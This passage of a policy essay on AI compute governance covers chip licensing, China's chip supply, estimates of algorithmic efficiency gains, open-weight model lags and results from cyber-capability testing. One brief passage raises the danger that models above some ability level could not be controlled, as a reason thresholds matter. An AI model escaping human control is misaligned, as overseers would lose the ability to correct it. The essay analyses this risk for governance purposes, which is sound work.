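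| Off-switch or hardware-enforced license | Stop a chip that has no current permit | Needs research and development |
| Remote disablement | Let an authority turn off chips from a distance | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Approval by several governments | Start a large run only if all parties sign | Speculative |

"Needs research and development" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. For workload checks, the unsolved problem is scale. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode, but the versions reviewed work on one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

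All of these features share a basic weakness, because the person the chip is supposed to restrain has physical possession of it. A well-equipped government could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Doing so for 32,000 chips would be slow and expensive, so the more serious danger is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run. The taxonomy therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors can look for, rather than chips nobody can tamper with.

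Hardware licenses would also do nothing about chips already sold, which lack the features that licensing requires. Those chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones, but a regulator who relied on hardware licenses alone would have to wait for that to happen.

Countries that import chips would have good reason to object to an off-switch controlled by Washington, and they could buy from another supplier if they had one.

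### China's own chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this compute comes from domestic chips and chips rented abroad. The November rule could cut off access to the rented chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably account for almost half of China's AI compute.

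Huawei accounts for only 3% of AI chip shipments worldwide, but Chinese chipmakers have a large share of their home market. Mills puts their share of China's AI server market at 41% in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55%, down from about 95% in 2022.

On paper, the best Chinese chips are no longer far behind the H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, has roughly 80% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but use domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

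Manufacturing is the harder limit. Chinese factories can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, which takes more steps and yields fewer working chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, the machine would need much more development before it could run continuously in a factory.

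Much of China's current production relies on foreign suppliers. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favors tougher controls, argues that China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment, imported high-bandwidth memory, foreign cloud services and capabilities copied from American models. Some apparently Chinese chips have contained foreign parts. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC.

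Congress may tighten the equipment controls further. The MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion DUV machines to China, the most advanced lithography tools that China can still buy. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to pass by the end of 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months.

### Whether controls delayed or hastened self-sufficiency

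The market shares look like evidence that controls backfired. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips bought domestic ones, and their orders helped Huawei and others pay for better products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow smuggling. The mechanism is plausible, but a model can't show how strong the effect has been in China.

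China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that loosening the controls to allow H200 sales helps Chinese companies train models in the short term but doesn't appear to alter the push for domestic chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this finding, because Beijing held them up, not Washington.

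Controls on chips and controls on equipment probably had opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. A ban on foreign chips gives them more customers, while a ban on the best chipmaking machines limits how many chips they can make. Nvidia's falling share in China is evidence of only the first effect, because a Chinese company can take 41% of a market that is short of chips without producing very many.

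Chinese developers seem to have less compute than they want. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's output. With several causes, nobody can say how many of the nine months are due to the controls.

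### What a second supply chain would change

If China joined a safety regime, inspectors could track Chinese AI chips from the factory much as they would track TSMC's. They would have more factories to visit, but the chips come from a small number of companies, and the Chinese government has more power over them than Washington has over Nvidia. Smuggled chips would be harder to deal with because their owners have never declared them to anyone. A Chinese register might record more of them if it promised not to pass suppliers' names to US prosecutors.

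However, chips would be a poor incentive for China to join. Belfield's proposal offers advanced chips to countries that meet safety standards, but the Chinese government has left 600,000 H200s in warehouses, so it doesn't seem very interested in the offer. Chinese developers would like the chips, but they don't make the decision. Beijing would have to accept the safety rules for its own reasons or in return for something else. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as caught between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls, and considers a middle course more likely than either.

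If China stayed out, denying it chips couldn't make its developers run safety tests. Even the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million H100-equivalents, is enough for 56 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Denial can still keep Chinese developers behind the frontier, because a single 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would use 18% of that compute. With a lead of six to nine months, developers elsewhere could delay three months for testing and stay ahead.

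Chinese chips could also weaken the rule in third countries. If Chinese factories ever produced a surplus, a developer that lost its American cloud account could rent from a Chinese cloud company. For now, China has few chips to spare while its own companies are renting abroad, so the developer would probably have to wait or do the tests.

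## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

How long compute controls stay useful depends heavily on how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers usually call this reduction algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from better data.

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes C(0) FLOP today will take

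$$C(t) = \frac{C(0)}{g^{t}}$$

after *t* years. At *g* = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Nobody knows *g* well. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected estimates whose error bars together stretch from 1.1 to 300.

Researchers compare models from different years by their effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gained since some chosen date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, the amount a developer would have needed for the same result with 2023 methods. With training compute growing fivefold a year and *g* at 3, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year.

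*g* can describe two different things, as Scher (2025) explains in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms. Catch-up may be faster, because followers can train on the leader's output and know that the goal is reachable. It is also easier to measure, because researchers need only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they have to guess what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with it. Catch-up progress matters more to how soon a dangerous capability spreads beyond the companies that first reach it.

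### Two ways to estimate the rate

The more direct method is to pick a test score and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to their compute over time gives *g*. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP and another used 10^24 a year later, *g* is 10.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so each line is based on a handful of models. Ho gives an example of how far off an estimate from so few models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain happened every month, *g* would be 5^12, or about 240 million.

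The other method is statistical. Researchers assume a formula for how capability depends on compute and release date, fit it to many models at once, and work out how much compute a year of progress saves. This makes better use of scarce data, but the estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The usual estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted statistical models to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. MIRI's draft treaty uses the rounded figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6. The estimate of 3 is now mostly of historical interest because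 the Ho study's data stop before the first reasoning models and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They then described a model's capability *S* as

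$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is training FLOP, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, that gives

$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on *k*. Llama 2 alone would put *g* at about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone at about 20.

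Scher instead drew lines using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. His twelve lines for models released between 2023 and 2025 show the compute needed falling by between about twofold and 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The 60 in his title is a weighted average, rounded up from 57, with weights he chose by judgment. Without the 30,000-fold line, which covers six models and less than seven months, the same weights give about 25.

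Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Scher's results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for what they could do. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. His own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold. Scher also considered that quite likely, so they disagreed much more about the method than about the forecast for that year.

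Inference has become cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what it cost to run models on the same benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of this, so the paper also looked separately at open-weight models, which many companies can host and therefore sell close to cost. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, it found that the price of running these models still fell about threefold a year for a given score.

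This matches the 2024 figure for training, but partly by coincidence. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation. Developers train small models on the output of the best models, so the small models improve as the best ones do. Running a small model can therefore become much cheaper even if the cost of training the best model does not fall.

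Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10. Unlike most published estimates, it is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, for which there is little public data. Eli Lifland surveyed similar evidence in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and estimated 6.3. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower, at 2.5. Tadepalli pooled four estimates but relied primarily on evidence about inference, because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

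| Estimate | What it covers | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 across Llama generations |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, 2024–2025 | 3 | None for the adjusted rate |
| Scher's calculation | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2–30,000 across score levels |
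| Scher's own guess | Catch-up over the next year | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's own guess | All training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

### How assumptions change the answer

Some developers have better methods than others at any given time, but the 2024 study assumes that all are equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how much this assumption could affect the study's estimates.

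If the developers with the best methods in a given year also train the smallest models, those models perform almost as well as other companies' large ones, and compute seems to help less than it really does. The statistical model then overestimates how much of the improvement over the years came from better methods. If the best developers train the largest models instead, it underestimates the contribution of better methods.

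To see which error was more likely, Whitfill compared the study's results with experiments that varied the amount of training data but not the method. The comparison suggested that the study had overstated the exponential growth rate about ninefold, so a factor of 3 a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13. He calls this a first-pass estimate, and I would not treat it as the likely rate, because direct comparisons between old and new models show much faster gains. For example, GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train, and Ho calculates from their scores on one exam that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

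The Rosetta Stone paper avoids much of this problem by estimating the effect of compute within each Llama generation. But that estimate, on which the paper's result depends most, is based on only twelve models.

Benchmark scores suggest that *g* varies by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fitted these limits to earlier generations of models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the old limits still held with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Tenfold yearly progress on every task should have raised the other limits too, unless scores were already close to the maximum.

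### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 2024 study's total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

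They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, such as an earlier way of telling the model where each word stands in a sentence. Most of these improvements each saved less than half the compute. Because the gains overlapped, all the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate ones. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team couldn't test, the total at this scale was about 76-fold, which left a gap of almost 300-fold to explain.

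The answer they propose is that a few inventions help large models much more than small ones. The main one is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. The team trained both at a range of sizes. To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match one trained with about 3 × 10^16, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

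The gap widens because the two designs follow different scaling laws. For both, the error that training can still remove falls as a power of compute:

$$L - L_{\min} = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

The team measured α at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as its compute to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger.

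The other important change was that developers corrected how they divided compute between model size and data. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the developer would increase both about 3.2-fold. The Kaplan rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as runs grew.

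Gundlach and Fogelson's team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

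The measured rate of progress can depend on which older method is used as the baseline. If nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017 and developers had simply built larger ones, each new model would still have looked more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of equal ability. In one calculation from *On the Origin*, the efficiency of a series of growing models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

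Small developers, such as a university or a hidden laboratory, may therefore gain much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. Methods that work best at scale give their full benefit only to the largest companies.

The 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation, though, because it is for runs at least 10,000 times larger than the experiments. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran for three days on eight old Nvidia chips. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.

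The basic finding, that algorithmic gains grow with scale, seems more secure than the estimates of their size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts it as conclusive evidence that the standard way of modeling algorithmic progress is wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the original paper may understate how much scale matters, because it treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies found larger gains that grow with compute. One put the gain at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold for 10^20 FLOP.

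### The case for better data

Ho points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so scale can't be the whole explanation. He also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold gain every year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, and it is hard to believe that design changes alone account for that.

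Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the missing improvement came from data. Early developers trained on scraped web text with little filtering. Developers now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and use existing models to generate examples of the skills they want. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

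Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with only 3% of the compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Someone has to reach a capability using the full amount of compute before anyone can distill it, so these savings make catch-up look fast without reducing the compute needed to reach the frontier.

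*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the most direct test. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold total expected if the two gains multiplied.

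The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier. It used tiny models, left out synthetic data and post-training, and couldn't measure improvements that only matter in large runs. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, data may explain less of the progress at the frontier than in their experiment.

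Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, provides a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes divides this 600-fold fall into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips, and eightfold from better data. The division is guesswork, and he says he isn't an expert on language models, but the 600-fold total comes from the training costs themselves. Removing the hardware gain leaves a 100-fold fall in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. Patel and Han's experiment, which also concerned small models, gave a similar result.

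Public data spreads as easily as algorithms do. A hidden laboratory can download the same filtered text as everyone else. It will have more trouble getting the expert-written examples that leading companies buy for billions of dollars, unless it can distill them from those companies' models.

### From 32,000 chips to 320

Take a capability that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 10^26 FLOP. The time until a smaller cluster can do the same job in 90 days is

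$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{reduction in chips})}{\ln g}$$

| Annual factor *g* | Years to 3,200 H100s | Years to 320 H100s | Years to 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han's experiment) | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 (the 2024 study) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 (Ho's guess) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 (Scher's weighted average) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ho's 80% interval alone runs from 1.2 to 6.6 years for the fall to 320 chips, so regulators can't plan their response around a single date. How soon the fall would undermine a compute threshold also depends on that response.

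Scale dependence could make the decline much slower than the table suggests. The historical rate of 3 partly reflects developers moving to larger runs, where the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was greater. That gain doesn't reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability if a developer already uses a transformer. Using figures from the first version of *On the Origin*, Forethought finds that between 2017 and 2025 efficiency improved 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only 155-fold for a run fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The annual factors are about 3.5 and 1.9, so a hundredfold fall would take 3.7 years at the faster rate and 7.3 at the slower one. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the transformer.

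The decline might also slow as runs get smaller. Suppose a new method's advantage grows with scale as strongly as the transformer's did. If it cut the compute needed 60-fold in a 10^26 FLOP run, it would cut it only about tenfold in a 10^24 FLOP run (60 ÷ 100^0.39). A developer with 320 chips would get a sixth of the benefit that a developer with 32,000 chips got.

This objection applies less to Scher's lines, because each follows a fixed score and growth in the largest runs doesn't inflate them in the same way. Their main problems are distillation and training for benchmarks. I therefore trust the last row least for a capability that benchmarks don't measure or that nobody has reached yet. For an existing capability that others can distill, a hundredfold reduction in compute in two to four years seems a reasonable guess.

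Small runs won't necessarily stay at a disadvantage just because scale has mattered in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting compute shortage might lead developers to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### How much compute it takes to find better algorithms

Limits on compute could slow the decline in compute requirements if researchers needed many chips to discover better methods. Barnett's 2025 study suggests that they often don't. About half of the 36 innovations in the study would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible if each project's total FLOP had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2.

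Limits on chips and limits on total FLOP affect different kinds of research. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in a little over a day at 40% utilization. Either limit would have to be extremely strict to prevent work like that. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, took almost no total computation but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Several of them were faster ways to do exactly the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a full model to show that the model would still work.

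Better chips explain only part of the growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. The speed of their hardware grew 2.1-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold, so they were also spending more. If the trend in total FLOP continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, excluding innovations that need almost no compute. Barnett thinks compute limits at this level might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times below the frontier runs of 2025.

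But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a strict limit, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that need little compute to test. The growth in compute therefore reflects what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

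The study covers only pretraining methods in open-weight models, so it can't show how much compute the leading companies needed for their secret methods or for reinforcement learning. It also counts every innovation equally. If *On the Origin* is right that two changes produced most of the gains, half of the 36 innovations could include both or neither.

Researchers would still have invented the transformer under a strict compute limit, but they probably would not have found the mistake in the Kaplan rule. The transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, and their design already outperformed the LSTM at that scale. The Kaplan mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and Byrnes notes that researchers needed a series of massive runs to find it.

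## Whether falling compute needs end the leverage

Better training methods help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given capability takes a smaller investment each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a more capable model each year, so the developers that spend the most reach capabilities nobody had before. A rule on the largest training runs can therefore keep covering the leading models for many years, even though it eventually stops covering each particular capability.

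Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, so both cheaper chips and better algorithms matter. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

### Why the largest developers can stay ahead

Suppose a leader always trains with ten times as much compute as a follower, both increase their compute fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. The follower then reaches each capability

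$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(5g)}$$

years after the leader. That is about ten months if *g* is 3 and seven months if it is 10, within the range of published estimates. The gap never closes, because both developers benefit equally from every new method. A follower whose compute doesn't grow at all would need 2.1 years or one year to reach the same capability, and would take longer over each new one.

In the basic model of Pilz and colleagues, every developer gets new methods at the same time, spends a constant amount and uses only the models it trains. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But some developers publish their models' weights, and thieves may steal the weights of others, so a follower can get a capability without training a model.

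The argument also assumes that more compute keeps producing more useful models. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and making them larger has been of little use since. If general-purpose models reached a similar ceiling, companies behind the leaders would catch up, and a rule on the largest training runs would cover companies whose models were no more dangerous than anyone else's.

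Diminishing returns to compute are a smaller problem for this leverage than a ceiling on capability. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, each extra point takes more compute than the last, but a tenfold advantage in compute always adds the same number of points. Pilz and colleagues warn that quickly diminishing returns could still work much like a ceiling if the extra points stopped making a model more useful.

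Overall scores show no sign of a ceiling yet. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026.

### Dangers that move with the frontier and dangers that don't

How much this helps a regulator depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of others or from reaching a certain level of capability. Competition between developers is about being ahead, so a rule on the largest runs can still spread the alignment tax fairly as compute needs fall. Hacking also depends partly on who is ahead, since an attacker's model does less damage if the defenders have a better one.

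A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a fixed danger. Unless defenses improve, it will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is today, however much the leading models improve. Suppose this capability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP and the license threshold is 10^26. The compute needed to train a model with this capability falls below the threshold after 2.1 years at *g* = 3 and after one year at *g* = 10. If the capability first appears in a run only slightly above the threshold, this happens almost immediately.

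Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and neither a fixed nor a rising threshold for frontier models would cover them.

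Another danger may be that nobody can control a model above a certain level of ability. The leading developers could recognize this and refuse to build such a model, but the access effect would keep increasing the number of developers able to build one. Their refusal would therefore only delay the danger.

### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap was slightly smaller in October 2025, at about three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The four-month gap amounts to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

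In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measured how long before its release for download a public closed model had first scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
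| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, 2026. The figures at release can also overstate how far behind the developer was. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4 but had offered the model through its own apps since October 24. That was 53 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Raschka notes that the figures could also understate the lag, because the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

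Sixty-four days is shorter than the three months of safety testing in the earlier examples. If a US rule had held Claude Fable 5.1 back for three months and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, Moonshot's model would have come out first. Moonshot might not have kept to its schedule, though, if it relied on learning from the American models that were already public. The gap has also usually been long enough to leave time for three months of testing. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

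These lags don't directly measure what a small developer can do, because some open-weight models take a lot of compute. For a few models, Epoch AI also estimates the training compute:

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
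| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 less than seven months after it with about 1/86 of the compute, and came close to GPT-5 less than six months after it with about 1/11. Both a license threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but missed Kimi K2.5.

This is strong evidence that a fixed threshold can stop covering a level of benchmark performance within months, but weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 used an unusual amount of compute for its score, and developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks. The error bars are also wide, and Kimi K2.5's score could be anywhere between 145 and 155. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on the output of larger models, its compute total also excludes the compute used for those models.

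### Hacking as a test case

Hacking is one of the few dangerous capabilities for which several groups have given leading models and the models behind them the same tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares them on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second is simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

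The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the separate problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Other groups have found similar lags. US government testers, whose findings NIST publishes, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compares models by how long their tasks take human experts, and its summary puts Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind. Barry reports a lag of 6-7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

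| Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate problems | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A lag of four to seven months therefore seems fairly reliable for this family of models, though all five rows cover one company. None of these comparisons controls for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Z.ai probably uses far less compute than the American leaders. GLM-5.2 may have taken more than GLM-4.7.

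The results for Moonshot's models are harder to convert into a lag in months. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 partly on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. The gap was large in July 2026, but it doesn't show when a leading model first scored 32%.

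Three months later, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33%. The 81% is also higher than the American models' 76.2%, but this doesn't establish that Moonshot caught up in three months, because Moonshot ran its own test and the two sets of testers may have given the models different tools or numbers of attempts.

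Comparing Moonshot's two models with each other is safer. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer model uses the same base, with much more reinforcement learning. Most of the rise from 33% to 81% therefore came after pretraining, so a threshold that counted only pretraining compute would have missed it.

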